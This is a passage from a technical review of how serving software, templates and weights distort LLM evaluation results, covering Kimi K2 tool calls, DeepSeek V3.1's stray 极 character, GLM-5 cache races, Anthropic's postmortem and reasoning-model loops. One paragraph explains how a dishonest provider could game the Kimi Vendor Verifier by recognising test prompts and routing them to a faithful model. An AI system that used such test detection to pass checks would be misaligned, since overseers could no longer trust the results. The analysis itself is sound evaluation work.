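In some of the remaining errors, the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. For example, it would call an image generator named img_gen because that tool had appeared earlier in the conversation, even though it wasn't in the current list. The engineer doesn't say how many errors were of this kind.

Moonshot AI's API prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked at the time. It uses constrained decoding, the method that vLLM already applied when a user required a call. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, the software sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero and samples from what is left. If m<sub>j</sub> is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability of token j is

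p′<sub>j</sub> = m<sub>j</sub>p<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> m<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>

Suppose the model has started a call and gives img_gen a probability of 70%, a search tool 20% and a page reader 10%, treating each name as one token. If img_gen isn't available, the Enforcer excludes it, and the search tool rises to 67% and the page reader to 33%. The model will then make a valid call to one of them, even if neither can help make a picture. The Enforcer also applies only after the model has opened a tool-call section, so it could not have restored the calls that went missing in the first vLLM run.

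Whether this safeguard is part of "the model" depends on what a study is about. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines its test subject as a "served model instance", which includes the checkpoint, precision, decoding settings and API behaviour, such as tool-call formatting. By that definition, which is the right one for someone choosing a service, the Enforcer is part of Moonshot AI's product, and a host that leaves it out offers a different one.

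A study of what the weights have learned should treat the Enforcer as separate from the model. Safety researchers may well want to know how often an agent tries to use a tool that its operator has taken away, but on an endpoint with the Enforcer, the measured rate will always be zero. Moonshot AI's perfect schema score therefore reflects the weights, the Enforcer and the renaming of old identifiers together. The model, rather than vLLM, may have caused some of the 318 errors. An unconstrained run on Moonshot AI's own software would show how many, but the post doesn't include one.

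A harness can also let the bad call through and return an error message. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long agent tasks, found no significant correlation between a model's success rate and how often its calls failed during execution, and suggests that the error messages may help models correct themselves. According to the paper, wrong tool names are more likely to hurt the final score, though leading models produced few of them.

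Constrained decoding has since become much more common. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) lists vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM among the engines that use its constrained decoding software for tool calls. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* reports that constrained decoding in vLLM 0.31 gives 100% schema accuracy on newer Kimi and DeepSeek models. Ubicloud, a provider, previously maintained its own modified vLLM to get that result.

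But researchers can't assume that constrained decoding is on. According to an older version of vLLM's documentation, vLLM accepts a setting called "strict" but ignores it when the model is free to choose whether to call a tool. In a newer version, the same setting turns on constrained decoding. An experiment that uses this setting will therefore run unconstrained on one version and constrained on another, with no error message from either. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag*, which documents a similar feature in its Dynamo serving software, lists the parsers that support it. With any other parser, Dynamo accepts the request but uses ordinary parsing.

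The safeguard can fail too. The bug report *tool_choice* describes a user forcing GLM-5.2 to call a tool on vLLM 0.24.0. Some requests hung until they timed out, apparently because the rules allowed no token that the model would generate. The user suspected that the rules didn't allow one of the model's special thinking tokens. Letting the model choose whether to call a tool solved the problem.

In the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, the provider Groq said that constrained decoding was still in development and that failed calls would meanwhile return an error so that users could retry. If a harness retries failed calls automatically and logs only the successful attempt, the model will appear more reliable than it is.

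### Similar faults in other agent setups

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* reports similar problems with the later Kimi K2.6, which failed 22 of 36 tool-call tests. The report attributes 21 of those failures to Dynamo itself. Most came from the parser and the API around it, which sometimes left tool calls in the model's reasoning text instead of passing them to the harness. After repairs, Kimi K2.6 failed two tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed all 46 of its tests on the unrepaired release.

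Software between the harness and the engine can also change the score. For *How to prevent AI inference stack silent failures* (2026), Murdock and Ranabhat of Red Hat ran gpt-oss-120b on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. They sent requests through one such program, OGX, and tried old and new versions of both OGX and vLLM.

| | Old vLLM (0.13.0) | New vLLM (0.18.0) |
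|---|---|---|
| Old OGX (0.4.2) | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| New OGX (0.7.1) | 43.6% | 51.4% |

Upgrading either program alone changed the score by only 1.2 points, which could be chance, while upgrading both raised it by 6.6 points. Red Hat sells the two as a tested bundle, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding fits the Kimi K2 case, where each component seemed reasonable on its own.

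How the harness passes the conversation history to the model also affects tool calling. Some researchers put the whole history into a single user message instead of passing it as separate turns for the template to format. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared the two methods on three Qwen models and found that separate turns improved multi-turn tool-calling scores by about 6–8%. A single message contains the same information, but not in the multi-turn format the model learned in training.

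*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports two such effects in its own harness. The harness gave models the names and descriptions of tools but not their schemas, so models guessed at argument names and wrote "duration" where the tool needed "duration_minutes". It also checked for a final answer before checking for a tool call, so when a model wrote both in one reply, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool. In the logs, this could look like a model inventing a result. The paper therefore presents its findings as conditional on the harness.

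*IntentKV* (2026), a paper on saving memory in agent runs, shows how difficult it can be to separate these faults from a model's real limits. Mistral's own software rejected any identifiers from SGLang that were not nine characters long, so every run that used a tool crashed on its second turn. The researchers fixed this to rule out the infrastructure, but the crash happened only after a first tool call, so it could not have explained their main observation that Mistral Small 3.2 made no tool calls at all under three different prompts. They also tested GLM-4-9B-Chat with a parser for a later GLM family and got unusable output. A suitable parser would have taken 100 to 150 lines of code, and they left it for future work, so their result gives very little evidence of how well that model uses tools.

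Template faults still occur in newer checkpoints. *Tool-calling compatibility* (2026) loaded 18 models' templates and found nine failures to meet its basic requirements for tool calling. This kind of test needs only the tokenizer files, so it can run on a laptop before anyone rents a GPU.

Kimi K3 came with no template in the usual format. Its prompt rules were in a Python file, which llama.cpp and several other programs don't run. A contributor to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 repository found that a community template, published within hours of the release, produced a different prompt from the official code whenever a conversation included tools. The contributor wrote a replacement, which matched the official code exactly on 24,000 random conversations. When another user tried it in llama.cpp, it failed as soon as a tool returned a result, because one of its variable names clashed with a built-in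 function. The earlier test, run in a different program, had missed this fault, which the contributor then corrected.

The contributor also noticed that the official code silently drops messages whose role it doesn't recognise, including "developer", which OpenAI's API now prefers for system instructions. A researcher who used that role would lose those instructions from the prompt and might conclude that Kimi K3 ignores them.

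### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI has an interest in showing that its own API is the best place to use its models. Its announcement, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, describes performance as inconsistent across vendors and also promotes the official API. The complaint is believable, given how badly the default vLLM setup performed, but the size of the gap between providers is less clear. Moonshot describes a "stark contrast" between its API and a third party's on one benchmark, and calls such differences widespread after testing various providers, but it gives no figures for them.

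In 2026, alongside Kimi K2.6, the developers released a broader test called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It includes the tool-call test and five other checks.

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification of API settings | Endpoints that don't enforce the required temperature, top-p and similar limits |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Broken image handling, in about five minutes |
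| MMMU Pro, questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Cache faults and quantization damage in long answers |
| K2VV ToolCall | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench, repairing real software | Failures over a complete agent run |

An endpoint must pass the settings check before the other checks begin. For comparison, the official API scores 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on the vision part of MMMU Pro, and 98.4 on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts. Outsiders can't run the SWE-Bench check because it depends on a sandbox that the developers haven't released. This is a significant gap for agent research, because the public tool-call test covers only one response at a time and can't show how errors build up.

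The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. That is a lot for a preliminary check, but Wu and colleagues note that 16 GPUs is also the minimum Moonshot AI specifies for running Kimi K2's 8-bit weights with a long context on this hardware. A group that can host the model can therefore run the test. Someone using a commercial endpoint needs no GPUs and pays for tokens instead.

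The developers also give providers early access to test models, so that providers can fix their software before a release. This should prevent many faults like those in the first vLLM run. But it encourages providers to fix whatever the test measures, so a good score may be weaker evidence that everything else works.

EvalScope has published 2,000 of the tool-call conversations, half of the full set. A dishonest provider could keep a list of them, send any request on the list to a faithful copy of the model, and send all other traffic to something cheaper. The test would then miss the smaller model, harsher quantization or outdated template that ordinary users were getting. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret only delays this, because a provider can record them as they arrive. Fresh questions prevent exact matching, but a provider might still recognise the style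 of a test. Statistical tests of an endpoint's output have the same weakness.

Researchers can avoid much of this by checking the experiment's own traffic, because a provider then can't treat the test differently from the experiment. The harness already has every tool call and the schemas it sent, so it can calculate schema accuracy and count calls to undeclared tools with almost no extra work. To measure trigger F1, a researcher can replay a sample of the same conversations on a trusted copy of the model.

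## Stray and garbled characters in DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-5: one symptom, two causes

The Kimi K2 faults affected most requests, so the engineer could change one thing and quickly see whether it helped. A stray character that appears once in thousands of requests is much harder to trace. Users of DeepSeek V3.1 and Z.ai's GLM-5 complained of odd characters in the middle of code. The DeepSeek V3.1 fault was very probably in the published weights, while the GLM-5 fault was in the software Z.ai used to serve the model.

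### The character 极 in DeepSeek V3.1

DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes inserted 极 ("extreme") where it made no sense. Efficient Ops' *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character "极"* describes code that wouldn't compile and JSON that wouldn't parse. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user reported that the character often turned up in file paths when the model edited an existing file as an agent. One wrong character in a path sends the agent to a file that doesn't exist, so someone reading the log could easily conclude that the model invents file names.

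According to IT Services Circle's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the 'Extreme' Token*, developers first saw the character on two providers, Volcano Engine and Chutes, and then on others. It also appeared on DeepSeek's own service. These hosts differ in hardware, settings and sometimes precision, but they all run the same checkpoint, which suggests that the checkpoint is the cause. A bug in vLLM or SGLang could also appear this widely, because many providers use the same engines. But an engine bug is a less likely explanation for the problem on DeepSeek's own service, since its developers presumably know how to run their model.

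Hosts could still output 极 at different rates. If the weights give it a small probability where it doesn't belong, a higher temperature or coarser quantization can make it more likely. A host with an unusually high rate may therefore be amplifying a fault that was already in the weights.

A user on the model's Hugging Face page started a thread whose title asks whether others have noticed the problem with 极, its traditional form 極, and the English word "extreme". These are three separate tokens with the same meaning, which suggests an error in the weights, because language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways. Software that scrambled token numbers or bytes would probably produce unrelated characters.

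DeepSeek's release notes don't explain what caused the error. Efficient Ops relays an observation that the tokens involved have adjacent numbers, which suggests that neighbouring tokens were mixed up. But token numbers are only labels, and adjacent numbers don't make two tokens more alike to the model. A mix-up of this kind would more likely come from software than from the model, and it would not explain the synonyms.

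The other two proposals concern training. One is that stray copies of 极 contaminated the training data and the model learned to reproduce them. The other is that the model learned to use the character as a shortcut, for instance to mark the end of something. Machine Heart's *Why GPT‑5 Models Keep Talking About Goblins* combines the two, stating as fact that the model picked up the character from badly cleaned data and wrongly learned to use it as a marker that ends a text or switches language. But the article dates the bug to the summer of 2023, two years before V3.1 existed, so it is weak evidence for either proposal. Testing them properly would require the training data, which DeepSeek hasn't published.

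The problem may be older than V3.1. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, alexchenyu described the same character, 极, appearing in English text from a quantized copy of an earlier DeepSeek model when the prompt was longer than about 50,000 tokens. The user blamed a mismatch between the quantized weights and the tokenizer, which would have turned some other token into 极. But a wrong tokenizer entry would change that token every time, and the user saw the fault only intermittently. Quantization noise on top of an existing weakness fits better, and would also explain why two different models produced the same character.

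### What the Terminus release changed

DeepSeek released new weights, V3.1-Terminus, on 22 September 2025. In the model card, DeepSeek says the update reduces mixed Chinese and English text and "occasional abnormal characters". Its release note makes a stronger claim, "no more random chars" (DeepSeek, 2025). Neither document mentions 极 or gives a rate before or after the change. The Cursor user said that Terminus fixed the bug, but that is one person's experience.

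The release is still good evidence of where the fault was. According to the card, Terminus has the same structure as DeepSeek V3 and, apart from the search agent, the same chat template as V3.1, so a provider could load it into the same engine and change nothing else. If the characters then became rarer in ordinary coding, the new weights must have been the cause.

DeepSeek also worked on Terminus's performance as an agent, so researchers can't treat it as V3.1 with one bug removed. The benchmark table in its model card shows uneven changes.

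| Benchmark | V3.1 | Terminus |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 2091 | 2046 |
| SWE-bench Verified (with tools) | 66.0 | 68.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (with tools) | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| BrowseComp (with tools) | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| BrowseComp in Chinese (with tools) | 49.2 | 45.0 |

The agent scores mostly rose. Removing stray characters from commands and file paths may have helped, but the table doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the other training. GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench barely moved, so a laboratory that checked V3.1 with those two scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A study that began on V3.1 should either stay on it and count the stray characters, or rerun its baseline on Terminus.

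The card also lists a different fault in the Terminus checkpoint itself. One group of attention weights doesn't conform to the 8-bit scale format UE8M0. In 8-bit storage, each block of weights shares a scale, which the engine multiplies them by to recover their approximate values. UE8M0 allows only scales that are powers of two. DeepSeek describes this as a known issue to be corrected in later releases and doesn't say what effect it has. An engine that reads the scales as stored may be fine, but one that rounds them to fit the format would turn a scale of 1.5 into 2 and make every weight in that block a third too large. Checking a model card for such notes takes a minute, but they are easy to miss when a provider hosts the model.

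### Tokens a model cannot handle

Some tokens, called "glitch tokens", cause trouble when the model reads them. They are usually strings that are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but rarely appeared in the model's training text, so the model never learned what they stand for. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison relays a simple test for them. The system message tells the model to repeat the requested string and nothing else, and the user's message contains a single token, which a model that is working properly will copy. DeepSeek's models interpreted the token " Nameeee", which begins with a space, as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

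DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so at 40 tokens per request the whole test uses about five million tokens. The tester should check that each string still becomes the intended single token inside the prompt, since the quotation mark before it can change how the tokenizer splits the text. Running the test at temperature zero also helps, because random sampling then can't cause a wrong copy.

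This test would probably not have caught the 极 fault, because the model can presumably repeat such a common character when asked. The fault was that it wrote 极 unprompted. The test is more useful for checking a study's inputs, such as usernames, code fragments or text in a rare language. It can also show that two endpoints differ. If only one copies a token correctly, with the same prompt and greedy decoding, their tokenizers, templates or weights may not match.

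### GLM-5 under load

GLM-5 is a 744-billion-parameter model that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, promotes for long programming tasks. In spring 2026, people using it in coding agents reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters. Z.ai told developers that it had reproduced the problem and that the problem occurred especially under heavy workloads, according to an email quoted in *GLM-5*, a page that collects news about the model.

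Z.ai described its investigation in a post called *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving: Lessons from Debugging GLM-5 at Scale*. The figures below come from *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, an unsigned news summary of that post. TraeAI, which summarises a Chinese news report on the same post, gives the same causes but no rates. Both accounts depend on Z.ai, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the causes.

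The engineers couldn't reproduce the bad output in a standard setup, which suggested to them that the model itself wasn't the main cause. They then imitated the live service, raised the load and varied how they divided the machines between prefill (reading the prompt and filling the KV cache) and decoding (producing the answer token by token). Under these conditions, between 3 and 5 requests in 10,000 produced bad output.

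At a rate of 4 bad responses in 10,000, an agent that makes 500 requests has about an 18% chance of getting at least one, if the faults are independent. Z.ai handles hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day, and every 100 million calls at that rate would include 40,000 bad ones.

The main fault was in how the servers reused memory. Prefill and decoding ran on different machines, and the prefill machine wrote the finished cache directly into the decoding machine's memory over the network. Z.ai's repair implies roughly this sequence:

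1. The decoding machine reserves a slot in its memory for request A, and the prefill machine starts to write A's cache there.
2. Something ends request A early. The decoding machine marks the slot as free while some of the writes are still on their way.
3. The decoding machine gives the slot to request B.
4. The late writes for A arrive and overwrite part of B's cache.

The model then continues B's answer with values that belong to another conversation. B's prompt and the weights are correct, so the saved transcript doesn't show what went wrong. Running the same prompt again will almost certainly produce a normal answer.

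After the repair, the decoding machine signals the prefill machine when a request has ended, then waits for confirmation that the slot is safe before reusing it. The prefill machine sends that confirmation only if it never started writing to the slot or has finished all its writes.

Z.ai also found that the model could read cached values before they had loaded. Its servers used a component called HiCache to load some reusable cache entries from elsewhere when a request needed them. To save time, this loading overlapped with the computation, but nothing ensured that it finished first. GLM-5's indexer, which selects the earlier tokens that the model will attend to, could therefore work from incomplete data. The engineers made the computation wait for the indexer's cache to load.

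Coding agents are especially likely to encounter this kind of fault because they resend long histories and so rely heavily on cache reuse. Short, unrelated benchmark questions sent one at a time involve little cache reuse.

According to the news summary, the repair to memory reuse cut the rate of bad output from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. These figures don't fit the reproduction rate of three to five in 10,000, which is 0.03% to 0.05%, or 30 to 50 times 0.001%. The test may have used a much heavier load than the live service usually carries, to make a rare bug easier to find. Or someone may have added a percent sign to plain fractions, in which case the rate fell from over 10 in 10,000 to below 3. Either way, it fell by a factor of more than three, but the absolute rate, which a researcher would need to know, remains uncertain by a factor of 100.

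### Speculative decoding as an alarm

Z.ai found a useful warning sign in speculative decoding, a technique it already used for speed. As Baseten explains, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. GLM-5 has a built-in component that makes these guesses. If the main model accepts several, the engine produces several tokens in little more time than it takes to produce one.

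In the standard method, if the draft gives token x the probability q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the engine accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection it draws a replacement in such a way that the final text has the same distribution as the main model's own. Averaged over the draft's guesses, the chance of acceptance is

Σ<sub>x</sub> q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ<sub>x</sub> min(p(x), q(x))

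The share of guesses the engine accepts equals the overlap between the draft's probabilities and the main model's. Suppose the draft gives "return" 90% and "print" 10%, while the main model gives them 60% and 40%. The overlap is 60% + 10%, so the engine accepts 70% of guesses.

Damage to the cache can lower or raise acceptance. If the main model reads the wrong values and assigns a high probability to a rare character, the draft model is unlikely to have proposed it, and acceptance falls sharply. Z.ai found that low acceptance went with garbled text and rare characters, and took it as a sign of a mismatched cache. In a repetitive loop, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same next token, so the engine accepts almost everything the draft model proposes. Z.ai linked abnormally high acceptance to degraded attention.

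Its servers now stop a response in either of two situations:

- the average accepted length falls below 1.4 tokens once the response is longer than 128 tokens
- the acceptance rate rises above 0.96

The wait of 128 tokens presumably keeps a few unlucky guesses at the start from triggering the alarm.

A threshold of 1.4 makes sense for GLM-5. BestHub's *Inside GLM-5* gives its average accepted length as 2.76 tokens with four guesses at a time, about twice the threshold. The threshold would suit GLM-5.2 less well. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, reports that this later model frequently reaches lengths of five or more, so its average could drop by half without triggering the alarm. Anyone who adopts this method should first record normal values for the same model, draft settings and type of task.

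The upper threshold is more likely to stop good responses. An agent that copies a long file with one small change produces very predictable text, so high acceptance is the intended result. The news summary gives no false-alarm rate. The alarm also doesn't distinguish a loop caused by a bad cache from one the healthy model would have produced anyway. A study of how often GLM-5 loops would therefore undercount loops on an endpoint that cuts them off, particularly if the harness retries those requests.

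Researchers who host a model themselves and use speculative decoding can log these statistics with almost no overhead. Commercial endpoints usually return only the text, so researchers who use them can at best search it for characters that don't belong and keep every aborted response.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

The best-documented case of this kind involves Anthropic's Claude models, which are closed. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic traced several weeks of worse answers to three problems in how the models were served.

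The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a one-million-token context window. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Routing was also "sticky", meaning later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

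On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers running on Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Users who wrote in English sometimes got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious syntax errors. DeepSeek's users were reporting what looked like the same problem that month.

The last bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To choose a token quickly, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The compiler's version of that method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations. An older workaround for a different precision problem had hidden the bug until engineers removed it in August. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools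 could change the result.

Anthropic gave several reasons why it took so long to find the bugs. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The three bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems.

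The last of those measures matters most for the comparison with GLM-5. An evaluation on an internal server with little traffic tests the weights and some of the software, but it can't find a fault that occurs only under live traffic. Anthropic had the weights, the logs and the engineers and still took weeks to diagnose the problem, so an outside researcher with a few odd transcripts from a provider shouldn't expect to find the cause by reading them.

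### Does the fault follow the weights or the server?

A researcher can often separate the two causes without finding the bug, by changing one side and keeping the other the same.

| Change | If the weights are at fault | If the serving is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same checkpoint on unrelated software | The fault remains | It disappears |
| Run another checkpoint on the same servers | It disappears | It may remain, perhaps in another form |
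| Increase the load | The rate hardly changes | The rate may rise sharply |
| Replay the text in the reference implementation | The stray token has a plausible probability | Its probability is close to zero |

The stray character in DeepSeek V3.1 probably came from the model's weights, since it appeared on many hosts and a new set of weights reportedly removed it. The fault in GLM-5 probably came from the serving system, because Z.ai saw it only when it recreated the conditions of its live service.

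Each comparison can mislead. Two providers may run the same engine, so the comparison needs unrelated software. A clean result on a second server means little unless the test was long enough and the server busy enough for the fault to appear. Sticky routing can send a whole test to one good or bad machine, so it helps to spread requests over many separate conversations. A fault can also come from pairing a checkpoint and an engine that each work well in other combinations, as happened with Kimi K2, and it will then disappear when either one changes.

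Replaying takes the least effort of the four for anyone who can run the checkpoint. The researcher gives the reference implementation the exact prompt and the model's output up to the first stray character, then reads off the probability of that character. Later stray characters are less informative because the context already contains earlier ones. If 极 has a probability of 0.2%, ordinary sampling would produce it about once in 500 tries at that point, so a server fault isn't needed to explain it. If the probability is one in a billion, chance is a very poor explanation, even for a log of several million tokens.

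If the researcher requested a top-p of 0.95 and the reference implementation puts the stray character well outside the tokens that this setting allows, a correctly run engine could not have sampled it. Either the endpoint didn't apply the setting or something damaged its computation, and in both cases the character isn't evidence about the model.

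## Reasoning models that loop: telling repetition from long thought

The cache faults behind GLM-5's garbled text also caused repetition, but reasoning models can repeat themselves even on a sound setup. Typically the model works on a problem for a while, then restates one thought until it reaches the token limit, so it never gives an answer. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this kind of repetition in 2020, calling it "neural text degeneration". Larger models and better training data made it less severe, but it returned with reasoning models.

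### Loops, over-reflection and overflow

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates useful reflection from excessive reflection and persistent looping. A looping model emits identical content, makes no progress and doesn't stop within its budget. An over-reflecting model keeps reconsidering after it has stopped making progress, and returns to similar points in different words. A program can check for looping, but to identify over-reflection someone has to judge whether, for example, the tenth check of a calculation added anything.

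A model that runs out of tokens may be stuck in a loop, or the limit may have cut off sensible reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) counts a run as overflow if the model uses 32,000 tokens without writing the marker that ends its reasoning, and tests for loops separately. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) ran 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. Stopping at the first token every run that never converged would have saved about 43.5% of the computation, but some of those runs might have reached an answer with a higher limit.

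Repetition can also be correct. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever, so a model that correctly writes out 500 places will repeat them many times.

A workable definition of a loop for most studies is a passage repeated word for word, at least three times in a row and over at least 2,000 characters, until the output reaches the token limit. The two minimums come from *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*. In over-reflection, the model keeps returning to the same points in new words, whether or not it then gives an answer.

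### Temperature, size and distillation

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The models were four distilled from DeepSeek R1, two OpenThinker3 models, QwQ-32B and two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. An answer counted as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

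Every model looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for the 32-billion version. Most models also looped more on harder problems. Under greedy decoding, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest third.

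The comparison between OpenThinker3 and QwQ-32B is the most informative about the cause, because OpenThinker3 was trained to imitate QwQ's answers. With greedy decoding, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its answers and QwQ in 4%. A model that had learned QwQ's behaviour exactly would loop no more often than QwQ, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

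They describe two ways in which such errors produce loops. In the first, the model has to choose between a productive step that is hard to identify and an easy one that leads back to where it was, such as restating a fact. Suppose the training examples take the easy step with probability p and the right productive step otherwise. If the student can't tell the right step from n − 1 wrong ones, it spreads the remaining probability evenly over all n. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step whenever

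p > (1 − p) / n

If the student gives going back a probability p of 30% and splits the other 70% evenly among five candidate steps forward, each of those steps gets 14%. Under greedy decoding, the student goes back every time because that is the most likely single step. At a temperature of 1 it would usually go forward, though often the wrong way.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model trained on a puzzle that required walking from a start, through a hub, to the end of one of five branches. Under greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the hub and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, a temperature of 1 largely stopped this looping, but the average walk still took 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly,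 at high temperatures the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped but still wrote much longer answers than QwQ.

A model can also loop without facing a hard step. When several options are equally good, a trained model still assigns slightly higher probability to one or two, and it tends to favor the same ones each time it returns to the choice. In another version of the puzzle, the model solved only 44% of cases under greedy decoding because it kept revisiting the same branches. It solved about 99% at every higher temperature tested. On a counting problem, OpenThinker3 similarly made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

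(The puzzle experiments had a setup fault of their own. The code never told the model which token was padding, so it trained on filler. The researchers retrained the affected models and report that the main conclusions held, though some details changed. The fault didn't affect the tests of published models.)

### A disagreement about size

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. They wrote 700 problems intended to provoke loops, including long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. The rates below are for a temperature of 0.6.

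| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| R1-0528-distilled Qwen3-8B | 6.3% | 9.1% | 15.4% |

Statement loops become rarer as model size increases in both families. The Qwen3 totals don't show this decline because numerical loops become more common. AIME problems rarely require hundreds of digits, so Pipis and colleagues were probably counting mostly statement loops, and the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

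Pipis and colleagues compared distilled students with their own teacher, which Duan and colleagues did not do. Still, the distilled model in the last row of the table looped about half as often as the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so distillation doesn't necessarily make a model prone to looping. How well the student learned may matter more.

Duan and colleagues also studied how a loop develops. Before a statement loop, the model usually gets stuck and writes a burst of sentences beginning with words such as "But" and "Wait". It first repeats the same ideas in new words, and only later repeats the words themselves. It attends mainly to the start of the context and the most recent 128 tokens. Once those recent tokens all belong to the repeated passage, they make the next repetition more likely, and the model's uncertainty about the next token drops to nearly zero.

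This explains why a model has trouble leaving a loop, and the errors in learning explain why it enters one. Neither explanation implies that a loop is inevitable once the text has gone wrong. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ the text that OpenThinker3 had written just before one of its loops, QwQ continued under greedy decoding without looping.

Raising the temperature helped in these tests too, but numerical loops persisted even at 1.0. Duan and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 to the open models throughout, so their rates don't show how the models behave without one.

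### Detecting a loop in the text

The simplest detector compares the end of the text with the text one cycle earlier. *EMO* (Xia, Tang and Deng, 2026), a paper on improving answers at run time, uses one that looks for exact cycles of 10 to 30 tokens. It is unlikely to mistake ordinary prose for a loop, but it misses longer cycles and any loop that changes slightly, for instance when the model numbers its attempts.

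Counting repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens, catches longer cycles and repetitions that aren't consecutive. Pipis and colleagues used a rule of this type. Their rule would also flag the 500 correct digits of 1/7, because the same 30-token sequence occurs about 78 times if each digit is one token.

Other detectors measure how much of the text is new. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of distinct tokens in an answer and the answer's compressed size relative to its original size. Both numbers fall in a loop, but they can also fall in a table or a long list, so the paper counts an answer as a loop only if it also reaches 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed.

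Xia and colleagues added a novelty detector because Llama 3.1 and 3.2 sometimes filled their whole budget with repetition. It works as follows:

1. Measure the rate of new tokens in a 400-token baseline window. If "new" means not seen earlier in the answer, a window with 180 new tokens has a rate of 45%.
2. Wait until the answer is longer than 4,000 tokens.
3. Measure the same rate in each of the last three 200-token windows.
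4. Stop the answer if all three rates are below a tenth of the baseline. Here the threshold is 4.5%, or nine new tokens per window.

If a 25-token cycle begins at token 4,500, all three windows will be below the threshold by about token 5,100. A single repetitive table is less likely to trigger the detector, because it would have to fill 600 tokens. But the long wait means that a loop that begins at token 600 runs for at least 3,400 tokens unless the exact-cycle detector catches it.

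Xia and colleagues report that the detector caught 97% of degenerate answers in a calibration set, with no false positives. The lack of false positives is more reassuring if the set included many normal answers. Zero in 100 would still be compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3%.

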